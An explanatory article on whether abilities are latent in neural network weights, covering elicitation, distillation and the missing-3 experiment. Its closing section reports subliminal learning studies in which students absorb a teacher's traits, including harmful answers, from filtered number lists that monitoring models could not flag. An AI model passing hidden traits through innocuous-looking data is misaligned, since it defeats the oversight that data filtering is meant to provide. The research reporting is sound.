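# Whether capabilities are latent in trained parameters before they appear in behaviour

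## What it means for an ability to be latent in a model's weights

A latent capability is an ability that a trained neural network does not show under ordinary prompting but does show after an intervention too small to have supplied it. The intervention can be a reworded request, a handful of training examples or a short round of reinforcement learning. Large networks often improve abruptly after such interventions. One explanation is that the network already had the ability and the intervention brought it out, which researchers call elicitation. The rival explanation is that the intervention gave the network an ability it lacked, which is called teaching or, in some papers, creation.

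Whether an ability is latent affects who can use it in a released model. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) notes that people with little data and computing power may be able to bring out a latent ability. The barrier is higher and more predictable if they must first teach the model the ability.

### How developers train a language model

A neural network is a long list of numbers, called weights, and a fixed recipe for combining them with an input. In a language model, the input is text cut into word fragments called tokens. The network passes numbers through a series of layers, multiplying them by weights, and the intermediate results are called activations. It then gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result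 by their sum. A program draws the next token from these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again. Since *e* to any power is greater than zero, no token has a probability of exactly zero.

Training starts from random weights. In pretraining, developers run the network over vast amounts of text and repeatedly adjust the weights to make the actual next token a little more probable. They save copies of the weights along the way, called checkpoints. Pretraining produces the base model, which continues text fluently but does not reliably answer questions.

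All training after that is called post-training. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers make the same kind of adjustment on worked examples, typically a request paired with a good answer. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model makes several attempts at a problem, such as one in maths, without being shown a worked answer. An automatic check marks each attempt right or wrong, and the adjustment makes the right ones more probable.

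Nobody can tell what a model can do just by reading its weights. One indirect method is to use a probe, a small classifier that researchers train to detect a piece of information in the model's activations, such as whether the sentence the model has just processed is true.

### Presence, access and explanation

To say that an ability "was already in the weights" is to make up to three claims, and they need different evidence.

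The presence claim is that the weights encode something that ordinary behaviour does not show. The usual evidence comes from probes. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) reviews studies in which signals in a model's activations predicted whether a statement was true even when the model's text was misleading. It also reviews studies that found, without using labels, directions in the activations that track truth. It concludes that models often have knowledge before their outputs express it reliably.

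However, a probe can find an answer that the model hasn't worked out. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) point out in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* that a language model's activations preserve all the information in its input. If a question determines its answer, a large enough classifier could therefore work out the answer from the activations by itself. So it matters how easily the information can be extracted. Even when a very small probe succeeds, it shows only that the information is readable, and the network's later layers may not use it.

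The access claim is that a small intervention brings the ability out in behaviour. Comparing scores before and after the intervention cannot establish this, because a latent ability and a missing one can produce the same score beforehand and, as *Excess Description Length* also observes, both elicitation and teaching raise the score. It helps to apply the same methods to a control network that never had the relevant training. Vergara-Browne and colleagues did this with Olmo3-7B, an open language model, on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. Their best result was 1.1% starting from random weights and 67.6% starting from the pretrained weights. Pretraining clearly contributed something that their methods could not supply alone, although the comparison does not show how much of the 67.6% those methods added.

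The explanation claim holds that past sudden gains came from releasing abilities the models already had. Nathan Lambert, a post-training researcher, argues in Interconnects' *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training* (2025) that post-training extracts and amplifies valuable behaviours in the base model. He compares this to Formula 1, where a team keeps its chassis and engine for the season and still gets much faster by working on the aerodynamics. One of his examples is OLMoE Instruct, an open model whose average score rose from 35 to 48 between two versions while most of the pretraining stayed the same. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) goes further and argues that post-training adds little, partly because base models can match their post-trained versions when both get many attempts.

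Lambert also sets out the opposing case. Developers have taught models specific skills with very large sets of examples, in one instance up to 14.3 million maths instructions, and performance kept improving. He replies that most of the gain comes early in such training. That fits elicitation, but effective teaching of a new skill would also produce the fastest progress at the start. He concedes that it is hard to know when a skill is entirely new to a model.

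Researchers can show that a skill is present and accessible in a base model and still be wrong about why the finished product has it. For example, a laboratory might show that twenty examples bring out the skill in the base model. But the company that sells the finished product may have trained it on a million examples, and those may have taught it much that the twenty could not.

### From a maxim about GPT-3 to "unhobbling"

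The modern form of the argument dates from the summer of 2020, when people outside OpenAI first gained access to GPT-3, then the largest language model. Many posted its mistakes as proof of what it could not do. The pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen answered, "Sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not the absence," a maxim that a commenter quoted on 18 July in the MetaFilter thread *The GPT-3 in Your MFA* (2020). In Gwern's experience, when GPT-3 failed, a different prompt or setting nearly always worked.

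A comment in *Replicating the replication crisis with GPT-3* describes one way a model can have an ability that its output doesn't show. GPT-3's temperature setting controlled how randomly it chose each token. At zero, it always chose the most probable next token, which for some prompts gave the wrong answer every time. But drawing several answers at a higher temperature and keeping the one with the highest overall probability could give the right answer almost every time. Suppose the model begins its answer with "The" 60% of the time and then continues in many different wrong ways, none with more than a tenth of that share. The other 40% of the time it begins with "It" and nearly always goes on to the right answer. The right answer then has a probability of almost 40%, and each wrong one has at most 6%, but a program that always picks the most probable first word will start with "The" and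 never reach the right answer.

The maxim that sampling can prove the presence of an ability but not its absence needs two qualifications. First, sampling proves presence only if luck is an unlikely explanation. A model that guesses at random on a four-way multiple-choice question will pick the right option at least once in ten tries 94% of the time. Second, it is logically true that sampling can't prove absence, since no number of failed prompts rules out a prompt that nobody has tried. But if this is applied without any limit, nobody can ever show that an ability is absent, and the claim that it is present becomes untestable too.

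In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, popularised the term "unhobbling" for the release of latent abilities in *From GPT-4 to AGI*, an essay in *Situational Awareness* forecasting AI progress. He compares language models to someone who must answer a hard maths problem with the first thing that comes to mind. Most people would do badly, but much better with a scratchpad. Models were in the same position until users began asking them to write out their steps, which is called chain-of-thought prompting. He says such improvements often need only a fraction of the computing used in pretraining. He cites tests by METR, an organisation that evaluates models, in which the GPT-4 base model completed 5% of a set of tasks, the version OpenAI released completed 20%, and later versions with better post-training, tools and supporting software completed nearly 40%.

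Aschenbrenner calls unhobbling the hardest kind of progress to quantify. Another problem is that the word covers two different kinds of change. Asking a model for written steps adds almost nothing that it lacked. Giving it a web browser, or a long input with a dictionary and grammar of a language it has never seen, adds a lot, and his list includes both. The METR figures mix the two kinds of change, so they measure how much the whole system improved but can't separate out how much of that improvement was latent in GPT-4.

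### Why latency needs a budget

The line between latent and absent abilities is hard to draw because, with enough effort, one can get any ability out of any network. Zeng and Lee (2023) proved a version of this in *The Expressive Power of Low-Rank Adaptation*. They studied LoRA, a lightweight kind of fine-tuning that freezes the original weights and adds a small correction to each weight matrix. The correction's rank is, roughly, the number of independent directions in which it can change the matrix. Under mild conditions, if the rank is high enough, some set of corrections will turn any frozen network, even a random one, into an exact copy of any target network that is no larger.

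Their simplest case shows where the ability comes from. Let the frozen network be a chain of *L* square matrices of width *D*, with no other operations, and let the target be a single matrix of the same width. Corrections of rank *D/L* in every layer are enough to reproduce the target exactly. With a width of 1,000 and ten layers, that is rank 100. A rank-100 correction to a matrix of this size takes 200,000 numbers to write down, so the ten of them take two million. The target matrix has one million. Nobody would say that the random network held the target in latent form when the corrections are twice as big as the target itself. (The theorem is also only about existence. Whether training would find these corrections is a separate matter.)

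Counting an ability as latent whenever a prompt alone can elicit it, without further training, is still too broad. In *Ask, and it shall be given*, Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2024) constructed a single transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, of fixed and finite size. They proved that for every computable function there is a prompt that makes this transformer compute it. The prompt contains the function as a list of elementary instructions, such as moving along a tape or writing a 0, and the transformer carries them out one by one in its written steps. No trained model works quite like this specially built transformer, but it would be odd to credit it with latent knowledge of chess when the chess program is in the prompt.

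A claim that an ability is latent is incomplete unless it states an extraction budget, meaning the examples, samples, parameters and computing allowed for bringing the ability out. The answer for a given model depends on the budget, and *LLM Capability Limits* (2026) notes that prompting, steering and fine-tuning can each expose a different fraction of a model's latent behaviour. Vergara-Browne and colleagues measure the budget in bits and found no principled threshold between a small budget and a large one. They are probably right, but "latent" is still a useful term as long as the budget is stated.

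### Two definitions from 2026

Balasubramanian, Lin and colleagues (2026) call a capability latent if prompting or steering can elicit it, and absent if the model needs explicit training to acquire it. Steering means adding a fixed set of numbers to a model's activations while it runs, which pushes them in a chosen direction. The researchers propose the Master Key Hypothesis, which holds that abilities correspond to such directions and that a direction found in one model can work in another after a simple conversion.

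To find a direction for step-by-step reasoning, researchers ran a model on the same questions with and without a request to think in steps, and averaged the difference in its activations. They then converted this difference to fit a second model and added it to that model's activations. Qwen1.5-7B solved 8.0% of the problems in the MATH benchmark when told to give only the answer, and 20.1% with a direction taken from the 14-billion-parameter model in the same family. Steering worked about as well here as explicitly asking the model for steps, which raised its score to 17.9%.

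A second experiment is harder to classify. The authors compared the small base model Qwen3-4B-Base with its post-trained version, extracted the difference as a direction, and added it to the larger Qwen3-14B-Base. On AGIEval Math, a set of exam problems, the larger model's score rose from 61.1% to 71.3%, above the 67.8% of its own post-trained version. The prompt already asked for steps, so prompting of that kind had not been enough. The extra skill was latent by the definition, since steering brought it out. But another of the paper's criteria sorts abilities by how much post-training improves them, and under that criterion the skill looked like something that post-training supplies. The authors acknowledge this conflict and call their definitions "functionally incomplete". The direction also came from a smaller model that had already been post-trained, so an extraction budget ought to include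 that training.

Their test for absence is weaker still. In the gemma-2 family, the same method raised the 9-billion-parameter model's score on GSM8K from 3.0% to 60.1%, but the 2-billion-parameter model's only from 5.8% to 9.5%. The authors read this as a sign that the smaller model lacks the ability. It may, since explicitly asking for steps raised its score only to 13.3%, but by Gwern's maxim, the failure of one or two methods can't be relied on to show that an ability is absent.

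*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (Li and Liu, 2026) defines a model's accessible support as the set of behaviours it can practically produce under finite budgets. Post-training elicits a capability when it makes behaviours within this set more reliable, and creates one when it changes the set. The word "practically" is necessary because softmax gives every possible text some probability, so by a strict mathematical standard even a random network can write a correct proof of any theorem.

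Their reason for thinking that much post-training is elicitation comes from the objective behind many reinforcement learning methods, which rewards good answers but penalises the model for drifting away from the base model. The ideal solution has a compact form. The new probability of an answer is proportional to

p₀ × exp(R / β)

where p₀ is its probability under the base model, R is its reward and β is the strength of the penalty. Training of this kind multiplies what was there before. Say a right answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and β is 0.1. Right answers then gain a factor of about 22,000 over wrong ones. If the base model was right 1% of the time, the ideal solution is right 99.6% of the time, which on a benchmark would look like a brand-new ability. If the base model was right once in ten billion attempts, the result is still only about two in a million.

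A weaker penalty would make the factor larger, so the formula sets no fixed ceiling. In practice, though, a model learning from its own attempts cannot receive a reward for an answer it never produces. Li and Liu single out answers behind what they call barriers, where success requires a long run of unlikely steps. If a solution takes twenty steps and the model gets each one right three times in ten, it will produce a complete solution about once in 29 billion attempts. More reward does not help much in such cases, but search, tools or credit for intermediate steps might. When they do help, Li and Liu count the result as creation.

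To find out whether an answer is rare or out of reach, one samples the base model many times. The standard measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, then all *k* fail with probability (1 − p)^k, and so

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 0.01 and k = 100, this gives 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. So a model that almost always gets a problem wrong on the first try will more likely than not solve it at least once in a hundred tries. The formula applies to one problem at a time, and averaging *p* across problems first can give the wrong result. If a model succeeds 2% of the time on each problem in half of a benchmark and never on the other half, its average *p* is also 0.01, but its pass@100 over the whole benchmark is about 43%.

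The same formula shows how much reachability depends on the computing budget. For p = 0.0001, the model gives at least one correct answer 1% of the time in a hundred attempts, and almost every time in a hundred thousand. The larger budget brings the answer into the model's accessible support without any change to the model. Li and Liu accept this, and treat reachability as relative to the base model, the sampling method, the evaluation method and the computing budget. They offer accessible support as a diagnostic concept, with no unique way of measuring it.

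The two definitions can classify the same ability differently. If a correct proof appears once in ten thousand samples, and no known prompt or steering direction makes it more common, it is within the accessible support for anyone who can draw that many samples, but Balasubramanian and colleagues' definition gives no grounds for calling the skill latent. A fact that never appears in any feasible number of samples but comes out under steering is latent by their definition, though it is outside the accessible support. To interpret either classification, a reader needs to know how many samples, or what kind of steering, the test allowed.

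## A digit classifier that recognises a 3 it was never shown

People who argue that neural networks have capabilities that do not appear in their behaviour often cite an experiment in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015). A small network learned to recognise handwritten 3s although its training images included none.

Averaging the predictions of many networks is usually more accurate than using any one of them, but running them all for every user takes a lot of computation. In 2006, Rich Caruana and colleagues showed that a single small network could learn to imitate the group. Hinton and colleagues generalised this solution and named it distillation. A student network trains to reproduce a teacher network's outputs on a set of inputs called the transfer set. In one of their tests, ten speech-recognition networks together classified 61.1% of short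 slices of sound correctly. A single network of the same size as each of the ten scored 58.9% with ordinary training and 60.8% after distillation from the group. Developers now use distillation to train small language models on reasoning written by large ones.

An ordinary label, or hard target, gives the right answer a probability of 1 and every other answer 0. Distillation uses soft targets, the probabilities that the teacher gives to all the possible answers. The probabilities of the wrong answers differ widely. For a photo of a BMW, a good classifier may give "garbage truck" a tiny probability, but one many times larger than it gives "carrot". Hinton, Vinyals and Dean called the information in these small probabilities "dark knowledge" in their slides of the same name.

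### Softening the teacher's outputs

The small probabilities are often too small to affect training, so distillation first enlarges them. It divides every logit by a number *T*, the temperature, before applying softmax:

qᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the logit for answer *i*, qᵢ is its probability, and *T* is the same temperature that controlled the randomness of GPT-3's sampling. At *T* = 1 the formula is the ordinary softmax, and a higher *T* spreads the probability more evenly across the answers.

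This table shows four possible answers for a picture of a dog. The probabilities at T = 1 come from an example in the *Dark knowledge* slides, and the logits are one set that produces them.

| Answer | Logit | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 20.6 | 90% | 58.0% |
| Cat | 18.4 | 10% | 37.4% |
| Cow | 6.9 | 0.0001% | 3.7% |
| Car | 0 | 0.0000001% | 0.9% |

For the dog at T = 5, 20.6 / 5 is 4.12, and *e* to the power of 4.12 is 61.6. The four exponentials add up to 106.2, so the dog's probability is 61.6 / 106.2, or 58.0%. The answers stay in the same order at any temperature, but at T = 5 the probabilities show that the picture looks more like a cow than a car, and the difference is large enough to train on.

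The student trains at the same high temperature and goes back to T = 1 afterwards. Its training cost is the cross-entropy,

C = −Σᵢ pᵢ log qᵢ

where pᵢ are the teacher's softened probabilities and qᵢ the student's. The cost is lowest when the two sets match. Each answer counts in proportion to the teacher's probability for it, which is why an answer at one in a million has almost no influence at T = 1. Hinton and colleagues got the best results by adding a second, smaller cost for missing the true label.

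At high temperatures, matching probabilities amounts to matching logits. Let the teacher's logits be vᵢ and the student's zᵢ. The gradient, which is the rate at which the cost changes as one of the student's logits changes, is

∂C/∂zᵢ = (qᵢ − pᵢ) / T

When *T* is much larger than the logits, exp(z/T) is close to 1 + z/T. Adding the same amount to all the logits changes no probability, so one can also shift them to average zero for each image. The exponentials for the *N* answers then add up to about *N*, and

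qᵢ ≈ (1 + zᵢ/T) / N  and  pᵢ ≈ (1 + vᵢ/T) / N

Substituting these into the gradient gives

∂C/∂zᵢ ≈ (zᵢ − vᵢ) / (N T²)

Apart from the constant N T², this is the gradient of ½(zᵢ − vᵢ)², so training pulls each of the student's logits towards the teacher's. Caruana's group had trained on logits directly, so their method is a special case of distillation. The gradient shrinks as the temperature rises, so Hinton and colleagues multiply the soft-target loss by T² when they combine it with the loss on the true labels. This keeps the soft targets' share of the training from falling at higher temperatures.

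Matching every logit is not always best, because ordinary training hardly constrains the very negative ones and they may be mostly noise. A lower temperature gives them less weight. Students with at least 300 units in each hidden layer did about equally well at any temperature above 8. With only 30 units per layer, temperatures between 2.5 and 4 worked best, probably because a network that small lacks the capacity to fit the noise as well.

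### Leaving out the 3s

The digit experiments used MNIST, which has 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images of handwritten digits. The teacher had two hidden layers of 1,200 units. Hinton and colleagues trained it with dropout, which switches off random units during training, and shifted the images by up to two pixels in any direction. The teacher made 67 errors on the test set. A smaller network, with two hidden layers of 800 units and neither dropout nor shifted images, made 146. When the same small network was also trained to match the teacher's soft targets at T = 20, it made 74.

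Distillation thus reduced the gap between the two networks from 79 errors to 7. The transfer set contained no shifted images, so the student benefited from the shifting only through the teacher's outputs.

Next, the researchers removed every 3 from the transfer set. The student made 206 errors, 133 of them on the 1,010 threes in the test set, so it classified about 87% of the threes correctly. It could learn what a 3 looks like because the teacher assigned every image of another digit some probability of being a 3. A 2 with a rounded lower half, or an 8 with a gap on the left, might get a slightly higher probability than other images of the same digit. To match these probabilities, the student had to learn which strokes make an image more like a 3.

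Most of the remaining errors occurred because the student's bias for 3 was much too low. A bias is a constant that a network's last layer adds to an answer's logit, whatever the image. Training had made this one too low because 3 was never the right answer in the transfer set. When Hinton and colleagues raised it by 3.5 and changed nothing else, the student made 109 errors, only 14 of them on threes, so it got 98.6% of the threes right. Errors on the other digits rose from 73 to 95 because the student now called a few of them 3s.

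They chose 3.5 because it gave the best result on the test set, so the correction used the test labels. A small rerun by the software project cybertronai, *MNIST distillation with omitted digit "3"*, avoided this by raising the bias until the average probability of a 3 matched the share of 3s in the training data, about 10.2%. Its student, trained on soft targets alone, went from getting 91.9% of 3s right to 97.8%, about the same as its teacher's 97.4%. This was a single run, but it suggests that the original result did not depend on tuning on the test set.

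In a harder version, Hinton and colleagues kept only the 7s and 8s in the transfer set. The student got 47.3% of the test set wrong. After they lowered the biases for 7 and 8 by 7.6, this fell to 13.2%. Those two digits make up about a fifth of the test set, so before the change the student must already have recognised at least 40% of the images of the other eight digits. Later researchers used noise instead of digits in the transfer set.

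### How much a soft target can carry

A hard label that picks one of ten digits carries at most log₂(10), or about 3.3 bits. A teacher's output also ranks the wrong answers. There are 3,628,800 ways to rank ten digits, so a full ranking can carry up to 21.8 bits, before counting how far apart the probabilities are.

The real amount is smaller than these upper limits. If the teacher ranked the wrong answers in the same order for every 2, the ranking would add nothing to the label after the first few examples. Soft targets help the student because they differ between images of the same digit, so the student can learn which 2s look like 3s. In an example from Hinton and colleagues, the teacher gives one 2 a probability of one in a million of being a 3 and one in a billion of being a 7, and gives another 2 the reverse.

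The paper's speech experiment shows how large the effect can be. A network with 85 million parameters classified 58.9% of sound slices correctly after training on about 2,000 hours of English. A second network of the same design, trained on 3% of that data with hard targets, peaked at 44.5% and then got rapidly worse as it fitted its training examples too closely. Trained on the same 3% with soft targets from the first network, it reached 57.0% and stayed there. The second network needed fewer examples only because the first had trained on all 2,000 hours, and the first network's soft targets could carry what it had learned from the other 97%.

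Hinton and colleagues did not report what raising the bias does for a student trained without 3s on hard labels alone, which would have been a useful control. Behrens and Zdeborová (2025) ran a more direct control in *Dataset Distillation for Memorized Data*. Their teacher memorised random inputs with random labels from 100 classes, and the student trained on the teacher's soft labels for 70% of those inputs. When they removed all of one class's examples from the student's training, it still did well on that class's examples in the other 30%. When they kept the examples but set that class's entry to zero in the soft labels for every other class's examples, accuracy on the class collapsed, while accuracy on the other classes hardly fell. The information about the missing class was in the small probabilities it received in the soft labels for other classes' examples.

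### Information or regularisation

Soft targets may instead help by regularising the network, which means stopping it from fitting its training examples too closely. The *Dark knowledge* slides themselves call soft targets "a VERY good regularizer", partly because they prevent a network from becoming too sure of its answers. Label smoothing can do this without a teacher. Developers take some probability from the right answer and spread it evenly across all the answers. With ten digits and 10% smoothing, the right digit gets 91% and each of the others 1%. If this works as well as distillation, the ranking of the wrong answers may not matter much.

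Furlanello, Lipton and colleagues found early evidence for this view in *Born-Again Neural Networks* (2018). They trained students with the same design as their teachers on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories, and the students usually did better than the teachers. They then shuffled the teacher's probabilities among all the categories except its top answer. The students still improved, but by less.

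*Revisiting Knowledge Distillation via Label Smoothing Regularization* (Yuan, Tay and colleagues, 2019) makes the fullest case, showing that distillation and label smoothing have the same mathematical form. Both mix the hard label with a second set of probabilities, which comes from a teacher in distillation and is uniform in label smoothing. A briefly trained teacher that got only 15.48% of images right still raised a student's accuracy by 2.27 percentage points, compared with 2.67 for a fully trained one. This result is weaker than it looks, because guessing among 100 categories would get only 1% right, so the bad teacher had learned something. Their other experiment is more convincing. It used an artificial teacher that always gave the right answer a probability of 99% and split the rest equally among the other categories, then softened these probabilities at a high temperature. This teacher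 contained no information about which categories are alike, yet it worked nearly as well as a real one.

*Understanding and Improving Knowledge Distillation* (Tang, Shivanna and colleagues, 2020) attributes the benefit of distillation to smoothing, similarities between classes, and the teacher's confidence in the right answer, which gives more weight to images that are easy for the teacher. On CIFAR-100, full distillation raised a student's accuracy by 3.43 points. Keeping only the teacher's confidence in the right answer, and giving all the wrong answers equal probability, still raised it by 2.57 points. Most of the gain therefore did not depend on dark knowledge about which wrong answers are plausible, although much of it did depend on having a real teacher.

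A year earlier, Hinton had co-written a paper with some of the best evidence against a pure regularisation account. *When Does Label Smoothing Help?* (Müller, Kornblith and Hinton, 2019) reran the MNIST experiment and got an error rate of 0.67% for the teacher and 0.74% for the student. It then trained another teacher with label smoothing in place of dropout. That teacher was better, at 0.59%, but its student was much worse, at 0.91%. If a student needed only soft labels and an accurate teacher, the second student should not have done worse than the first.

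Their explanation is that label smoothing erases information from the teacher. It pushes the teacher to treat every image of a class as equally unlike all the other classes, so the teacher no longer distinguishes a 2 that resembles a 3 from one that resembles a 7. To measure this, they took 600 training images from two classes in another dataset and estimated how much the difference between the two classes' logits revealed about which image the network was processing. Late in training, the estimate fell to slightly more than one bit, just enough to tell the two classes apart. The second MNIST teacher was also trained without dropout, so that comparison doesn't isolate the effect of label smoothing, but they found a similar pattern in a more controlled experiment on photographs.

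Much of the disagreement comes from how much data the students had. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (Lanzillotta, Sarnthein and colleagues, 2025) compares distillation with label smoothing on different fractions of the training set, using a teacher trained on all of it. The next table shows these results beside the earlier ones, all as percentage-point gains on CIFAR-100. The gains for Furlanello and colleagues are measured against the teacher and averaged over four network designs.

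| Study | Student's data | Control | Gain from control | Gain from distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Furlanello and colleagues | All | Shuffled wrong answers | 0.38 | 0.99 |
| Yuan and colleagues | All | Artificial teacher | 2.50 | 2.67 |
| Tang and colleagues | All | Label smoothing | 1.36 | 3.43 |
| Lanzillotta and colleagues | All | Label smoothing | 0.47 | 2.12 |
| Lanzillotta and colleagues | 10% | Label smoothing | 0.38 | 25.46 |

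A student trained on all the teacher's data can learn most of the same things from the labels, so the teacher adds little enough for regularisation to account for a good part of it. With a tenth of the data, the student relies on the teacher for what it would have learned from the missing images, which smoothing can't supply.

This also helps explain why a large recent study reached the opposite conclusion. Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025), in *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks*, trained over 4,000 models on images, sound and text. As a control, they replaced the teacher with one that gave every answer the same probability, which often produced the most accurate students. Real teachers often made their students only slightly more like themselves, and where the resemblance was strong, students had picked up the teacher's mistakes more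 than its correct answers. They conclude that distillation works more as a regulariser than as a reliable way to transfer knowledge. But their main experiments gave student and teacher the same data, where one would expect a teacher to add least.

Regularisation can't explain how the classifier recognises 3s it was never shown. A uniform target gives 3 the same probability for every image, so it contains no information about what a 3 looks like. Regularisation also can't explain how a student learns unseen labels that follow no pattern. In another experiment by Behrens and Zdeborová, a GPT-2 model memorised 6,000 sequences of random numbers, each with one of 1,000 random labels. A student trained on the model's soft labels for 80% of the sequences gave the right label for 65% of the others, compared with 0.1% for guessing.

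### Where the ability was

The information was real, then, but it was in the teacher's outputs. Hinton and colleagues argue that people too easily identify a network's knowledge with its parameter values, and propose to define it as a learned mapping from inputs to outputs. This definition lets them describe moving the same knowledge into a network of a different size, with completely different weights.

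On that definition, the missing-3 experiment shows that a network's top answers don't fully reveal the function it computes. A user who saw only the answer "2" would not learn that the teacher's outputs also reflected the image's resemblance to a 3, but could learn it by printing all ten probabilities. The experiment gives no evidence that weights contain abilities that appear in none of the outputs. The teacher's ability to recognise 3s was not hidden either, since it had trained on about 6,000 of them and identified them in its top answers.

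Distillation taught the student to recognise digits. For each of about 54,000 images, the student received ten numbers from a network that could already do the task. That is far too much information to claim that distillation only drew out an ability the student already had.

The later change of bias is a better example of elicitation. One number can't describe the shape of a 3, so the student must already have had what it needed to recognise the extra threes. But there was little left to bring out, since it got 87% of threes right before the change. The student trained on 7s and 8s is a stronger case, because changing two biases by the same amount took it from 53% to 87% correct over all ten digits. Much of that ability was latent if we look only at its top answers, but it was visible in the logits throughout. Images of a 4 or a 6 got higher scores for the right digit than other images did,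 though not high enough to beat the scores for 7 and 8.

The teacher also had to have the ability before the student could. Behrens and Zdeborová trained teachers to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113, and stopped some when they had memorised their 3,830 training sums but could not yet do new ones reliably. Students trained on these teachers' outputs at T = 10 were no better at new sums than the teachers, even after training for five times as long. At T = 0.1, where soft targets are almost the same as hard labels, the teacher made no difference, and students with enough examples eventually learned to add by themselves.

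## Students that learn digits from a teacher's outputs on noise

The student that learned to recognise 3s had trained on images of other digits and on the teacher's probabilities for all ten. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) trained a student on noise images, using only teacher outputs that don't correspond to any digit, and it still learned to classify digits. They use "subliminal learning" for any case in which a student picks up a teacher's trait or skill from data that has no apparent connection with it. Nature published the peer-reviewed version in April 2026 as *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*.

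### A preference for owls in lists of numbers

Their main experiment used language models. The teacher was a model instructed to love owls. The researchers had it write lists of numbers, such as "285, 574, 384", and discarded every answer that did not fit a strict format, so that only numbers remained. They then fine-tuned a copy of the original model, without the instruction, on these lists. This student named owls as its favourite animal much more often than the original model did.

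Fine-tuning on numbers might change a model's favourite animal regardless of which model generated them. To rule this out, the researchers trained a control student on numbers that the original model generated without the instruction. In *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, Li, Ying and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with cats and the open model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The original model named cats in 3.1% of its answers, the control student in 2.9%, and the student of the cat-loving teacher in 91.1%.

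The method also worked for other animals and for trees, and when the teacher wrote computer code or step-by-step maths reasoning instead of numbers. Students of a teacher that gave harmful answers also began to give harmful answers, even after the researchers had removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666.

Cloud and colleagues read many examples to check whether the filter had missed subtle references to owls, and found none. Language models that they prompted to look for the traits could not reliably detect them either. Better evidence is that numbers from a teacher based on GPT-4.1 nano affected a student based on the same model but not one based on Qwen2.5. If the numbers referred to owls in a way that any model could pick up, both students should have changed. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o did affect each other, probably because OpenAI trained both from the same checkpoint.

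Later work found that some of the effect can transfer between different models. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), a Qwen student and a Llama student trained on the same million number sequences from a Qwen teacher with a preference for cats. The Qwen student named cats in 57 to 80% of its answers, depending on the settings, and the Llama student in a few percent, compared with none in 1,000 before training.

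In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) separately varied the starting weights, pretraining data and design of small language models. Some transfer remained after each change, but it was usually much weaker. Among the students that beat every control, the median gain in the probability of the teacher's animal was 35.3 percentage points when teacher and student came from the same Pythia model. It was 0.8 points when the two had different starting weights and were trained on their pretraining data in a different order.

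They also found that part of the signal can be very simple. They replaced the teacher's numbers with random numbers that matched only how often the teacher began a list with each number. This kept 40 to 92% of the effect in Pythia models. Cloud and colleagues had found that shuffling the numbers across the teacher's answers removed most of the effect in GPT-4.1 nano, so order must have mattered more in that model.

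### Digits from noise

The digit version is easier to analyse because the outputs the student trains on are separate from the ones that show its skill. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, ran it 100 times with a network that has 13 outputs and two hidden layers of 256 units. Ten outputs are the logits for the digits, and the other three, the auxiliary logits, don't represent anything.

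1. The researchers give the teacher and the student identical random starting weights.
2. They train the teacher on 50,000 labelled digits, using only its ten digit logits. The auxiliary logits have no target, but they change anyway because they depend on the same hidden layers.
3. They generate 60,000 images of random noise and run the teacher on them.
4. They train the student to match the teacher's three auxiliary logits, after softmax, on these images. The student's digit logits play no part in the training.
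5. They test the student on 10,000 real digits, using its ten digit logits.

The students got 55.3% of the digits right on average, compared with 10% for guessing. Individual runs ranged from 26% to 76%.

Li and colleagues located the learning in a similar network with 20 auxiliary outputs. Their student scored 8.4% before distillation and 75.2% after it. The score stayed at 8.4% when they trained only the auxiliary output weights, but reached 73.1% when they trained only the hidden layer. So the student learned through the hidden layer, which its auxiliary and digit outputs share.

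### Why a single step moves the student towards the teacher

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that helps to explain this. It applies when the teacher and the student start with the same weights and training has moved the teacher's weights a small distance. If the student then takes one sufficiently small step of gradient descent towards the teacher's outputs, on any inputs, its weights never move away from the teacher's, and they move closer except in a special case.

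The idea of the proof fits in a few lines. Let Δ_T be the list of changes that training made to the teacher's weights, and let *J* be a table of how much each output changes when each weight changes slightly. For small changes, the teacher's outputs now differ from the student's by

J Δ_T

If the student's cost is half the squared difference, one step of gradient descent with step size η changes its weights by

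Δ_S = η Jᵀ J Δ_T

To see whether the student moves in the teacher's direction, multiply each of its changes by the teacher's change to the same weight and add up the results. The sum is

Δ_T · Δ_S = η ‖J Δ_T‖²

The right-hand side is a positive step size times a squared length, so it cannot be negative. It is zero only if, to this approximation, the teacher's training did not change its outputs on the chosen inputs.

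In a network with two weights and one output, where *J* is (1, 2), moving the teacher's weights by (3, −1) raises its output by 3 − 2 = 1. With a step size of 0.1, the student's weights then move by (0.1, 0.2). The student's second weight moves the opposite way from the teacher's, but the dot product of the two changes is 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1, which is positive, so on balance the student has moved towards the teacher.

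This argument requires the teacher and student to start from the same weights. If they didn't, their outputs would differ for reasons unrelated to the teacher's training, and the student would have a different table *J*. The final expression would then no longer be a square and could have either sign.

The theorem covers only one small step, but real training takes hundreds or thousands. Kitkana and Arora therefore checked, throughout training, whether the changes that helped the student match the auxiliary logits also helped it classify digits. They did on 78% of steps, but the directions that improved the two tasks were only slightly aligned. Their average cosine similarity was 0.0075, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle.

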